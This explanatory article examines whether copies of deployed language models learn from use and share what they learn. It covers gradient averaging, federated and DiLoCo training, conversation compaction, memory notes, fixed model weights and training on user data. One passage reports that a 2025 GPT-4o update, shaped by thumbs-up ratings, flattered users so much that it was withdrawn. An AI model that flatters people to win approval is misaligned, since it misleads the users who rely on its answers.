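# Do AI copies learn from use and share what they learn? Continual learning in deployed language models

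## What does it mean to say that AI copies share what they learn?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn most of what they know before the public uses them. A company trains a model on a very large body of text, releases it, and runs many copies of it at once for its customers. People, by contrast, keep learning as they work. Continual learning is the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skills from experience without losing earlier ones. Researchers disagree about how much of this ability today's models have once they are in use, how much it matters, and how soon better methods might supply what is missing.

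People often treat a claim by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as settling this debate. Its best-known form comes from a May 2023 interview in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. Hinton said digital systems differ from biological ones because "you have many copies of the same set of weights", and the copies can learn separately and share their knowledge instantly. He compared them to 10,000 people among whom "whenever one person learnt something, everybody automatically knew it". He added that this is how chatbots can know so much more than any one person.

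Whether this is true depends on when the learning happens, and that takes a little vocabulary to state.

### Weights, training and use

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and the weights hold the model's lasting knowledge and skills. In a 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton described a weight as the number of votes one unit casts for whether another should switch on. He called moving a weight from 2.4 votes to 2.5 "a little bit of learning". A large model has roughly a trillion weights.

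Training sets the weights. Hinton explains it with a network that has to recognise birds. The weights start out random, so when the network sees a picture of a bird it gives a useless answer, say 0.5 for "bird". Backpropagation then works out, for all the weights at once, which way to nudge each one to raise the answer to 0.501. After a vast number of these nudges, the network is good at recognising birds. A language model is trained to predict the next word in documents that people wrote. Hinton told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, in another transcript from The Singju Post, that this resembles the way early Go programs learned by predicting the moves of expert players.

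After training, the developer runs the finished weights to produce answers. This is called inference, and it does not change the weights. One running session of a model is an instance, or copy. A solicitor drafting a letter and a programmer fixing a bug may be using two instances of the same model at the same time, with identical weights.

An instance can still improve during a session. The model can take into account a certain amount of text at one time, called its context window and measured in tokens (pieces of words). If the solicitor pastes in three old letters, the instance will write the next one in the house style. If she corrects a mistake, it will probably avoid that mistake for the rest of the session. In-context learning means doing better on a task in this way, because of what is in the context window, while the weights stay the same. The correction has no effect on the next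 session unless a person or a piece of software stores the text and puts it back into the context window.

A model can learn in two periods. Training-time learning changes the weights before a model, or a new version of it, is released. Deployment-time learning is any lasting improvement a model gains from being used, whether in its weights or in stored text. In-context learning alone does not qualify, because it does not last.

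### How Hinton reached the claim

Hinton came to the idea while trying to work out how analog computers could run large language models on 30 watts instead of megawatts, as he told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). Analog hardware saves power by exploiting the physical quirks of a particular device, so whatever the device learns works only on that device. Hinton called this kind of computation mortal because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies.

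Some readers doubted that the barrier is as strict as he claimed. In *Hinton*, the LessWrong user the gears to ascension (2023) argued that one could scan such a chip, copy it imperfectly, and then train the copy to imitate the original until the remaining differences hardly mattered. That may well be right about chips, but it wouldn't work for people now, since nobody can scan a living brain in that detail or write the result into another one.

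At the beginning of 2023, while working on the analog problem, Hinton concluded that digital machines had an advantage that brains could never have. He argued that digital computers use a lot of energy and need very precise manufacture, but that the same weights behave the same way on any machine that runs the same instructions. A developer can therefore make as many exact copies of a trained network as the available hardware can hold. Brains cannot be copied this way. In the 2025 interview, Hinton said that seeing every connection strength in another person's brain would do him no good, because his own neurons work slightly differently and have different connections.

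People therefore have to teach each other through language. One person produces sentences, and the other tries to work out how to change their own brain so that they might have said them. At the EmTech Digital conference in early May 2023, Hinton gave the example of quantum mechanics. If he understood it and wanted his listener to understand it too, he said, the process would be long and painful for both of them.

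Copies of a model can share what they learn without using language. According to Coconote's machine transcript of that talk, *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, Hinton asked the audience to imagine 10,000 copies, each working on a different subset of the data. Each copy works out how its weights should change to handle its own subset. The copies then share these proposed changes, and all of them apply the average. They end up identical again, and each now reflects data it never processed. The average is meaningful because the copies are exact, so a given weight does the same job in each one. The connections in two brains don't match up this way.

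### The bandwidth estimates

Hinton said in 2025 that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information and that people who talk to each other are lucky to transfer 10 bits a second. He estimated that digital copies can share trillions of bits a second, which makes them "billions of times better than us at sharing information". He repeated the estimate in a 2026 podcast interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, saying that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes. At 10 bits a second, a person would need more than 3,000 years to say that much.

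These rough figures measure the size of the message, not how much a copy learns from it. Suppose one copy processes a single sentence of 100 bits and calculates a proposed change for each of its trillion weights. Everything new in that update came from the sentence. A second copy with the same weights could receive the 100 bits of text, do the same calculation, and arrive at the same update. Exchanging weight changes saves the second copy from repeating the calculation, so ten thousand copies can process up to ten thousand times as much data as one copy in the same period. That is a very large gain, though much smaller than "billions" suggests.

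People cannot save that work. Every physics student has to learn quantum mechanics from the beginning, no matter how many others have already learned it. This difference seems a sounder basis for Hinton's comparison than the ratio of bits, and it holds even if his estimates are off by a factor of a thousand.

### Training or use?

"Whenever one learns something, all of them know it" could mean two things. On the training reading, copies pool what they learn while a developer is training the model. On the deployment reading, copies working for customers pool what they learn from that work, like a law firm whose 10,000 human associates each wake up every morning knowing everything the others found out the day before.

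The claim that AI copies share what they learn is true of training, and it comes close to describing how companies build large models. It is false of models whose weights stay fixed after release, as they normally do.

Hinton's examples mostly support the reading that copies share what they learn during training. At EmTech Digital, he described copies processing subsets of a dataset. In the interview with Thompson, he said each copy "can look at a different part of the dataset". He said GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, knows so much more than a person because many copies on many machines had gone through the whole internet. In 2025, he again described clones looking at different parts of the internet. Even the BBC interview fits, because Hinton ended by explaining how chatbots had come to know what they already knew, which they had learned in training.

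Near the end of the EmTech talk, in May 2023, he also said that learning from direct experience of the world was still to come. He described digital intelligence as first absorbing everything people ever wrote, "in a fairly slow way", as ChatGPT had been doing. After that, he said, it could start to get direct experience of the world and learn much faster.

Hinton's later lectures followed the same pattern. *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), a keynote to a conference of computational linguists that July, was meant to compare digital and biological intelligences. That autumn, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton described thousands of identical agents that look at thousands of datasets and share what they have learned "by averaging their weight changes". His abstract is the most careful short statement of the claim, and it names GPT-4 and Gemini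 as the result. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, a report on a talk in Toronto that autumn, mentions the same advantage of copying and sharing. Hinton reused the title of the autumn abstract for a public lecture at Oxford in February 2024, which the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) describes.

Some of Hinton's wording does suggest that copies learn during deployment, however. His BBC remark doesn't mention training. At EmTech, he made a point about quantities of data by comparing a doctor who has seen a thousand patients with one who has seen 100 million and has noticed trends that nobody could find in a small sample. A developer could get the same effect by training a model on 100 million old records, but doctors see patients at work, so a listener will naturally picture an AI doctor that gets better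 with every appointment. In the 2026 interview, he ended by saying that each copy will benefit "from the experience of all the others", and most people associate experience with doing a job.

Retellings then took the claim further. The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton* repeated the line about 10,000 people but left out the sentence before it, about copies of the same weights, which explained how the sharing works. Sara Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, wrote for the MIT Sloan School of Management that models "are able to continue learning and easily share knowledge". The sharing comes from the talk she was reporting, but "continue learning" is her paraphrase, and a reader in 2023 could easily have taken it to mean that ChatGPT was improving from one conversation to the next. After the Oxford lecture, Nathan Gardels, the editor-in-chief of *Noema* magazine,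 quoted Hinton accurately on agents and datasets and then wrote of an "ever-compounding acquisition of virtual omniscience". None of these writers states outright that a released chatbot passes on what it learns from its users, but they make it easy to think so.

The two readings support different conclusions. Pooling during training explains why a new model knows about so many subjects on the day of its release. If copies also pooled what they learned during use, they would form a workforce that improves together every day, which people often assume when they argue about the risk from AI.

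### Earlier and parallel versions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described such a workforce nine years before Hinton's interviews. His *Superintelligence* (2014) lists the advantages that a digital mind would have over a biological one, including faster components, more storage, and software that people can edit, copy quickly and exactly, and give the same goal in every copy. Another advantage is memory sharing. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of an AI program that synchronise their databases from time to time, so that every instance knows what any instance learned in the previous hour. This is what the deployment reading describes, though Bostrom offered it as something that future systems could do. He added that direct transfer requires a common format for memories, so it would not work between just any two machines. Copies of one language model meet that condition automatically, but a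 language model has no database of facts to which an instance could add an entry. Its knowledge is spread over the weights, which do not change during use.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, applied the idea to companies in a January 2025 essay, *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like*. He argued that people pay too much attention to how smart a single AI might be and too little to the collective advantages AIs have because they are digital. A company could copy its best engineer, including their judgement and unwritten know-how, as many times as its hardware allowed. The copies could also merge what they knew, whereas human staff need years to teach one another. Copying works with fixed weights, because every instance starts with whatever skills training has put into them. Merging also requires the copies to learn from their separate jobs and get those lessons back into something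 they all share, since a firm's knowledge comes largely from doing its business. Released models do not do this through their weights, and within months Patel was arguing that their inability to learn on the job was a serious obstacle to their usefulness.

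## When do copies of a model really pool their learning?

The merging that Patel wants for companies already happens inside every large training run. The developer spreads the work over thousands of chips, and groups of chips hold separate copies of the model. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) call this method, data-parallel training, the default way to train large language models. Hinton's phrase about agents that average their weight changes refers to this procedure.

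### Averaging gradients

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a model is on some examples. A gradient lists, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Training therefore moves each weight in the opposite direction, and a setting called the learning rate controls how far. Gradients are what the copies average in data-parallel training. With K copies on the same weights w, an equal batch of examples for each, gradients g₁ to g_K and a learning rate η, every copy applies this update:

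w_new = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K) / K

The average of the K gradients is exactly the gradient that one machine would compute from all the data. This is because the loss over all the examples is the average of the K batch losses, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. If the batches differ in size, each gradient counts in proportion to its number of examples. Eight copies with 1,000 examples each take the same step as one machine with 8,000 examples, in roughly an eighth of the time if communication is fast.

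### A model with one weight

A model with one weight, w, predicts y as wx. Its loss on an example is half the squared error, ½(wx − y)², so the gradient is (wx − y)x. Copies A and B both start at w = 1. Copy A gets the example x = 1, y = 3, and copy B gets x = 2, y = 2.

Copy A predicts 1 where the answer is 3, and its gradient is (1 − 3) × 1 = −2. Copy B predicts 2, which is right, so its gradient is 0. The average is −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, both copies move to w = 1.5.

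Copy B's weight has changed even though the gradient from its own example was zero, and B now predicts 3 where the answer is 2. At the next step B's gradient is 2 and A's is −1.5. Their average, 0.25, moves both copies to a weight of 1.375. With further steps the weight settles at 1.4, the best single weight for the two examples together. A single machine training on both examples would go through exactly the same weights.

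If each copy learns alone until it fits its own data, A reaches w = 3 and B stays at w = 1. Averaging them gives w = 2, where the mean loss over the two examples is 1.25. The mean loss is 0.8 at w = 1.4 and 1.0 at w = 1, where both copies began, so averaging has produced a worse model than the one they started with.

The average is wrong because it counts both copies equally. B's input is twice as large as A's, so B's example is four times as sensitive to a change in the weight. Counting B four times gives (3 + 4 × 1) / 5 = 1.4, the right answer. This difference in sensitivity shows up in the gradients at every step but not in the two finished weights, 3 and 1.

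Between the extremes, the result depends on how long the copies work alone. The table shows where the shared weight settles if the copies keep learning and averaging. The learning rate here is 0.1 because at 0.5, copy B alone would overshoot back and forth forever.

| Steps each copy takes alone before averaging | Shared weight in the end |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.79 |
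| Until each fits its own example | 2.00 |

More rounds of averaging do not fix this. If each copy always fits its own example completely, it ends at 3 or 1 wherever it started, so the average is 2 every time.

### The same start and frequent synchronisation

Pooling through weights requires frequent synchronisation, as the example shows, and the same starting weights. Suppose B had started at w = 2 while A started at 1. B's gradient would be 4 and A's −2, and the average of 1 would move A to 0.5, away from the best answer. The copies would also always stay one unit apart, because they apply the same update at every step.

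Different starting points make averaging work even worse in a network with many units. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, giving each network 600 images that the other never saw. When the two started from different random weights, averaging them gave a bad model. When they started from the same random weights, the average did much better on the full set of images than either network alone. This is probably because the random starting weights determine what each unit learns to detect, so averaging networks with different starts can combine a weight that helps detect a loop with one that helps detect a vertical stroke, giving a weight that helps with neither.

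When copies start with uncoordinated weights, adding more of them can increase the rounds of communication they need. In *Initialisation and Network Effects in Decentralised Federated Learning* (2024), the number of rounds grew in proportion to the number of networks raised to a power between 0.4 and 1. Going from 16 copies to 64 would then multiply the rounds by between 1.7 and 4. A better choice of starting weights reduced the problem.

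Instances of a released model run on identical weights, so they meet the requirement of a common start. But they compute no gradients while they work for customers, so they have nothing to synchronise. A company could fine-tune several versions of one model on different jobs and merge them afterwards, but this risks the kind of drift that took the toy model to 2 instead of 1.4.

### Parallel attempts in reinforcement learning

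Once a model has learned to predict text, much of its remaining training is reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and each attempt gets a score. This is the part of training most like copies learning from experience and sharing what they learn.

The developer starts many instances on the same weights and gives them problems that software can check, such as a maths question with a known answer or a program that must pass its tests. Suppose eight instances attempt one problem and two succeed. A success scores 1 and a failure 0, so the mean is 0.25. In a common form of the method, each attempt's influence is its score minus the mean, +0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure. For each attempt, the training software computes the change in the weights that would make that attempt more likely, multiplies it by the attempt's influence, and averages the results over all eight. The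 new weights make the two successful attempts more likely and the six failures less likely.

The next batch of instances runs on the updated weights. If one of the successful instances checked its answer by putting it back into the equation, every later instance is slightly more likely to do the same, even on other problems. This does pool the instances' experience, but the learning happens in the weight update, which uses all the attempts. The instance that found the trick ran on fixed weights, so it did not itself learn the trick and pass it on.

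This kind of pooling needs tasks with reliable scores and attempts with varied results. If all eight attempts fail, each scores the mean, so none has any influence on the weights. When one instance fails in an instructive way, the other instances learn nothing from it unless the developer has found a way to score the instructive part.

### Training with less communication

When copies exchange gradients at every step, one slow or broken chip can hold up the rest. If each chip failed once a year, a run on 1.2 million chips would suffer a failure about every 26 seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) reports simulations of this case in which data-parallel training spent only 58% of its time on useful work, even with software that could carry on with fewer chips. Engineers therefore have a practical reason to ask how rarely copies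 can synchronise without drifting too far apart.

McMahan and colleagues developed federated learning for mobile phones, which hold useful but private data and have slow connections. A server sends the current weights to a group of phones, each phone trains on its own data for a while, and the server averages the weights they return. In simulations, the best settings needed fewer rounds of communication than averaging one gradient from each phone per round, but the saving depended on how the data was divided among the phones. Training a network to recognize handwritten digits with 99% accuracy took 626 rounds with gradient averaging and 18 with the best federated setting. When most phones held images of only two of the ten digits, the saving was smaller, with 483 rounds for gradient averaging and 173 for the best federated setting, and several federated settings did worse than gradient averaging.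 On Shakespeare's plays, with one simulated phone for each speaking role, the best setting cut 3,906 rounds to 41, but too much training between averages could make progress stall or reverse.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the idea to language models at Google DeepMind. Each copy trains alone for a few hundred steps and then sends out the change in its weights. The system averages these changes and treats the result as a gradient. Simple averaging worked poorly, so the system also adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous update. If the copies take a single step between exchanges and use the simplest update rule, the method is equivalent to data-parallel training.

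The main experiment used eight copies of a small model with 150 million weights, starting from the same partly trained version. They synchronised 128 times, once every 500 steps. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each point in a text, so lower is better. The pooled model reached 15.02, against 15.30 for data-parallel training, which used the same data and computing power but exchanged gradients 500 times as often. One copy training alone for the same period reached 16.23. Giving each copy different kinds of text made hardly any difference by the end, which is encouraging for pooling copies that do different jobs.

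Copies that synchronised less often did somewhat worse. Those that synchronised every 1,000 steps ended with a perplexity 2.9% higher than those that did so every 50. Using more copies can also raise the loss, although larger models seem less affected. Charles and colleagues found that eight copies synchronising every 30 steps had a loss 3.9% higher than data-parallel training for a model of 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher for one of 2.4 billion. At the larger size, two copies had a slightly lower loss than data-parallel training. The researchers then trained models of 4 and 10 billion weights that outperformed data-parallel training with less than a hundredth of the communication.

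In 2026, the Decoupled DiLoCo Team reported training a model of 5 billion weights as eight copies that ran at their own speeds, while a central program updated each part of the weights every 24 steps. The model averaged 69.8 on a set of text tests, against 70.1 for data-parallel training. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports training a model of 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. According to the same post, linking eight data centres would take 0.84 gigabits a second with this method and 198 with the conventional one.

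In one experiment by the team, the model scored higher when the central program merged several copies' work together than when it merged each copy's work as it arrived. The copies ran on two kinds of chip at different speeds, so merging without waiting usually meant merging one copy's work at a time. Compared with waiting for all eight copies, this lowered the average score from 54.4 to 51.4 on text and from 37.6 to 25.7 on images. A short wait, which let several copies' work go into each merge, recovered nearly all of the loss. The model had only 2 billion weights and was trained briefly, so the size of the loss may not carry over to bigger models.

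Pooling can work even when the participants don't know each other. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, with up to 20 participants at a time who could join or leave freely. Participants each trained for 30 steps, about 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging what their copies had learned. Because anyone could join, software tested contributions on sample data and rejected those that did not help. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad exam, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as much text. It scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, at 80.6% against 84.3%. The comparison is loose because the two models learned from different data. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* judged that the model would have pleased users in 2023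 or 2024 but looked old-fashioned in 2026.

Researchers are still reducing how much copies need to synchronise. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies the interval between synchronisations during the run and so communicates 27% less often than DiLoCo. In *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026) drop the full exchange and let each copy average with a few others at a time, with results close to DiLoCo's. Copies can therefore pool their learning without ever being quite identical, but they still have to keep averaging with one another throughout the run.

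### Bits exchanged and knowledge gained

These experiments also test Hinton's estimate that copies exchange a trillion bits when they average their changes, or about one bit per weight. In the Covenant run, each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 weight changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, and saved the rest to add to later rounds. That is about 0.22 bits per weight, once every 30 steps. DiLoCo exchanged 500 times less data than data-parallel training and performed slightly better. Neither run went badly, which suggests that the number of bits exchanged doesn't measure how much the copies learned from each other.

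A model also cannot retain more than its weights can hold. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts GPT-4 at about a trillion weights, or 3 × 10¹³ bits, which is an estimate from outside OpenAI. Suppose each copy in such a training run sent a trillion bits at each of 100,000 steps, a plausible number for a large model. Each copy would then send 10¹⁷ bits in total, more than 3,000 times what the finished weights could store. Nearly all of those bits would repeat, correct or cancel others.

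Ord's figures come to about 3 bits of storage for each token the model read. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update never contains more information than the data behind it, so the earlier example of the 100-bit sentence holds generally.

Reinforcement learning yields even less information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, sets out the usual calculation. When a model learns to predict text, each token can supply up to log₂ V bits, where V is the size of its vocabulary. Covenant-72B has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, so its limit is 18 bits per token. A pass-or-fail score supplies at most one bit for an entire attempt, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If ten thousand instances each worked through one long task, their scores would together supply at most 10,000 bits, about as much as a hundred of Hinton's sentences.

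The blog post's author accepted this reasoning for a long time, then found it hard to reconcile with how well reinforcement learning kept working. Part of the explanation may be that the value of a bit depends on what the model already knows. A single pass-or-fail result can favour a good method that the model could already produce but seldom chose, and this may have a large effect on its work. Counting bits can therefore overstate or understate how much a model learns.

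A better comparison between copies and people counts the examples each needs to reach a given skill, and people need far fewer. McMahan and colleagues mention an efficient training run that learned ten handwritten digits in 50,000 steps of 60 images each, or 3 million viewings. A child manages with vastly fewer, though a child has also spent years learning to see. For language, someone reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would need nearly 3,000 lifetimes of sixty years to get through 10¹³ tokens. Hinton wrote in his 2023 abstract that chatbots can learn "thousands of times more than any one person", which looks about right as a count of text read. Some of the extra reading goes into breadth, since no person knows as many subjects as GPT-4 did. But people become competent in a language or a profession on a tiny fraction of that reading, so much of what copies gain by pooling makes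 up for how little each one learns from an example.

Adding copies has diminishing returns too. In the DiLoCo experiments that gave each copy a different kind of text, going from one copy to eight cut perplexity from 16.23 to 15.02, and sixteen copies reached 14.91. Sixty-four copies reached only 14.96, despite processing four times as much text as the sixteen. A single copy that took eight times as many steps in sequence reached 14.72, which was better than eight copies pooling their learning.

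The lessons from a job may be small enough that bandwidth hardly matters. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared full fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, small sets of extra trainable weights added to a frozen model. The adapters did worse on very large datasets like those of initial training, but they could hold the essential information in the datasets that developers typically use afterwards. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 conference paper, offers a way to estimate how much predictive information such weights can absorb, and so to forecast when an adapter will be too small. If what an instance learned in a month of work fitted into an adapter, sending it to every other instance would be easy, and the hard part would be getting the instance to learn it.

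## What happens to what a deployed model learns in use?

Suppose the solicitor's assistant drafts a letter that gives a client 14 days to reply. She tells it that her firm allows 21. It corrects the letter, and the next three letters it drafts that afternoon all allow 21 days. It has learned the rule in the ordinary sense, but its weights have not changed, so the rule must be stored somewhere else.

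### In the conversation

The rule is in the text of the conversation, so this is in-context learning. Each time the solicitor sends a message, the software passes the model the whole conversation so far, including her correction, and the model works out its reply from that.

A new conversation starts without the user's correction, but if she reopens the old one a week later, the software gives the model the earlier text and the model applies the correction again. Her colleague's instance never receives that text, although it runs on identical weights.

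A conversation can become very long before it fills the model's context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, the length of several long novels. Written messages alone will rarely fill it. An agent, a model that works through a long task using tools such as a browser or a command line, fills it much sooner because every file and web page it opens takes up space.

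Developers have two reasons to shorten a conversation well before the window is full. Anthropic warns that quality gets worse as a conversation grows, and longer conversations also cost more. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and twice that when a request exceeds 272,000 tokens. A 900,000-token conversation therefore costs $18 each time the user adds a message, or about $1.80 if the server still has the earlier text in a cache. A 20,000-token summary would cost 20 cents even without the cache.

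### In a summary

Compaction replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary that the model writes. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that a developer's program can request the summary when it suits the task, or the server can produce one automatically once the input reaches a set size. That size must be at least 50,000 tokens, according to an Anthropic guide for developers. Developers can also keep the most recent messages word for word, so that the summary covers only the earlier ones.

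A correction that the solicitor made early in a long session may be lost, because it falls in the part the model summarises. A good summary would include "the firm gives clients 21 days to reply", but a poor one might include only the fact that she corrected a deadline, without the number. Anthropic lets developers write their own instructions for the summary, in case the standard summary drops something that matters later.

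A long task may need compaction several times, and every summary has to keep the rule. If each summary had, say, a 95% chance of keeping it, the chance of still having it after ten rounds would be about 60%.

OpenAI also offers compaction, with a size limit that the developer chooses. Its server returns an encrypted item that carries forward the important parts of the earlier conversation. OpenAI does not intend people to read this item, so the solicitor and the developer of her software cannot look inside to check whether the 21 days are still there and can only ask the assistant.

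Some software deletes old material instead of summarising it. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes how a developer can clear the results of earlier tool use, such as the contents of files an agent opened. If the agent had found the 21-day rule in the firm's handbook and never repeated it in its own messages, clearing the handbook's text would also remove the rule.

### In a note

A summary lasts only as long as its conversation. The main assistants have memory features that can carry a lesson into new conversations. These features are a form of external memory, in which software stores text outside the model and puts it back into the context later.

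OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024. ChatGPT can save short notes about a user, either when the user asks or when the model selects a detail to keep, and the user can read and delete them. In April 2025 OpenAI added a second kind of memory that draws on the user's past conversations without needing saved notes. Google gave Gemini both kinds between late 2024 and early 2025. Anthropic introduced memory for Claude in the autumn of 2025, with a summary that users can read and edit. It also gave developers a memory tool that lets Claude read and write files in a folder stored on the developer's own system.

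Suppose the assistant saves the note "Firm gives clients 21 days to reply". When the solicitor opens a new conversation the next morning, the software puts the note into the context and the first draft is right. This counts as deployment-time learning because the improvement lasts. It is fast and exact, and she can undo it by deleting the note.

The note helps only when the software supplies it to the model, and by default it belongs to her account, so her colleague's assistant still writes 14 days. Notes also work only for things that can be written down, such as a deadline. A feel for which clients will take a letter badly and need a phone call first is much harder to put into a note, and an experienced solicitor may not be able to explain how she knows.

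### Are the weights really fixed?

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a correction was saved in an assistant's memory or changed the model's weights, because the assistant would behave the same way in both cases. Evidence about whether the weights have changed therefore has to come from the developers.

According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, the name a program uses to request a particular model. An updated version gets a new ID. The rule covers Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Announcements*.

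Anthropic adds that the software around the model can change while the weights stay the same. This software includes the safety filters and the procedure that picks each word from the model's predictions. Updates to it occasionally cause small differences in behaviour, and Anthropic says they are the most likely explanation when a model with an unchanged ID starts to act differently. A customer who thinks Claude has learned something from its users is therefore probably noticing one of these updates, or a memory feature.

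OpenAI tells developers that they can use snapshots of GPT-6 Astra to "lock in a specific version of the model" so that its performance and behaviour remain consistent. OpenAI doesn't mention weights, but a snapshot's weights are probably fixed, since its behaviour would be hard to keep consistent if they kept changing as the model learned from users. The same presumably applies to the successors in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Customers can't change the weights either, since OpenAI does not offer fine-tuning for GPT-6 Astra. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that fine-tuning isn't available for the newer model either.

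Google's wording is the loosest: it tells developers that its stable models "usually don't change", which leaves room for exceptions and doesn't mention weights. Google lists Gemini 4 Argon, the first of its newest family, as stable, and Google Cloud's *Google models* lists the later Gemini 4 Neon, Hydrogen and Carbon as generally available. Developers can also request the "latest" version of a model, which Google switches to each new release with two weeks' notice. An app that uses the "latest" version could therefore improve suddenly without having learned anything from its users.

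Consumer apps can also keep the same model name when the weights change. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT several times in 2024 and 2025 without changing its name. Each update replaced the old version with a separately trained one, so the weights were still fixed between updates.

### The slow route to the weights

Developers can still train later models on what people do with a current one, if they are allowed to use that data. They usually aren't allowed to use data from businesses. A third-party summary also titled *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI does not train on data customers send through its API unless they opt in. OpenAI keeps the data for 30 days to check for abuse, and approved customers can arrange for it to keep nothing. Anthropic has similar arrangements, and its *Compaction* confirms that they also cover compaction summaries.

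Personal accounts have different rules. As of 2025, OpenAI trained on conversations in the personal versions of ChatGPT unless the user switched this off, and Google used Gemini conversations to improve its models while the user's activity setting was on. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people with personal accounts to choose whether it could train on their chats, and said that if they agreed, it would keep those chats for up to five years.

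If the solicitor works through her firm's business account, her correction probably stays in her notes, as her clients would insist. This also means that developers have the least access to conversations in which people do skilled paid work, which would teach a model the most about a job.

Even when developers are allowed to use a conversation, they process it heavily before it affects any weights. OpenAI described its process in a 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It took prompts that people had typed into earlier versions, removed near-duplicates, kept at most 200 prompts per user and filtered out personal details. About 40 contractors then wrote good answers to some prompts and ranked the model's own answers to others. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used its predictions as the scores in reinforcement learning.

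Users therefore influenced which questions the model practised on, and the contractors decided what a good answer was. The process was not meant to preserve facts such as one firm's 21-day rule. This is sensible for a model that serves every firm, because another firm may allow 14 days and would not want its letters to change.

Developers also use ratings from users, which can make models too agreeable. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later explained that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that it had not tested specifically for flattery before the release.

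Several months can pass between a conversation and the release of a model that could have learned from it. The table gives the intervals for three models from November 2026.

| Model | Released | Previous version | Interval | Knowledge cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 75 days | 18 May |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | GPT-6.1 Sol, 29 September | 49 days | not given here |
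| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Claude Fable 5.1, September | about two months | June |

*OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the OpenAI release date, and the date of GPT-6.1 Sol comes from OpenAI. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) gives the month of the earlier Claude release. TrustList and TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) report the cutoffs, which mark roughly where a model's knowledge of the world ends.

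New versions now come out about every two months, but these two cutoffs fall five or six months before release. A cutoff is only a rough guide, because it usually describes the large body of text used in the first stage of training, and developers may add newer material, such as ratings, later. Even so, something a user taught ChatGPT in September 2026 is unlikely to have affected the model OpenAI released in November.

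Not all customers move to a new version. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic will keep Claude Fable 5.2 available until at least November 2027. A firm that stays with it will keep using the same weights for a year, whatever Anthropic's later models learn.

### Retraining within hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has shortened this process from months to hours. It first tried this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how Cursor trains Tab on the suggestions that users accept and reject, and contrasts this with the practice of most other developers, who release a new model every few months.

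The training is reinforcement learning with a simple score. In the version that Jain uses to explain it, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average score for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The score is positive only when p is above 25%. With a 40% chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion scores 0.15 on average, so the model should show it. With a 10% chance, it scores -0.15, so the model should show nothing. Training pushes the weights towards the right threshold, so nobody has to write a rule about when to interrupt a programmer. Cursor's real score is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's length.

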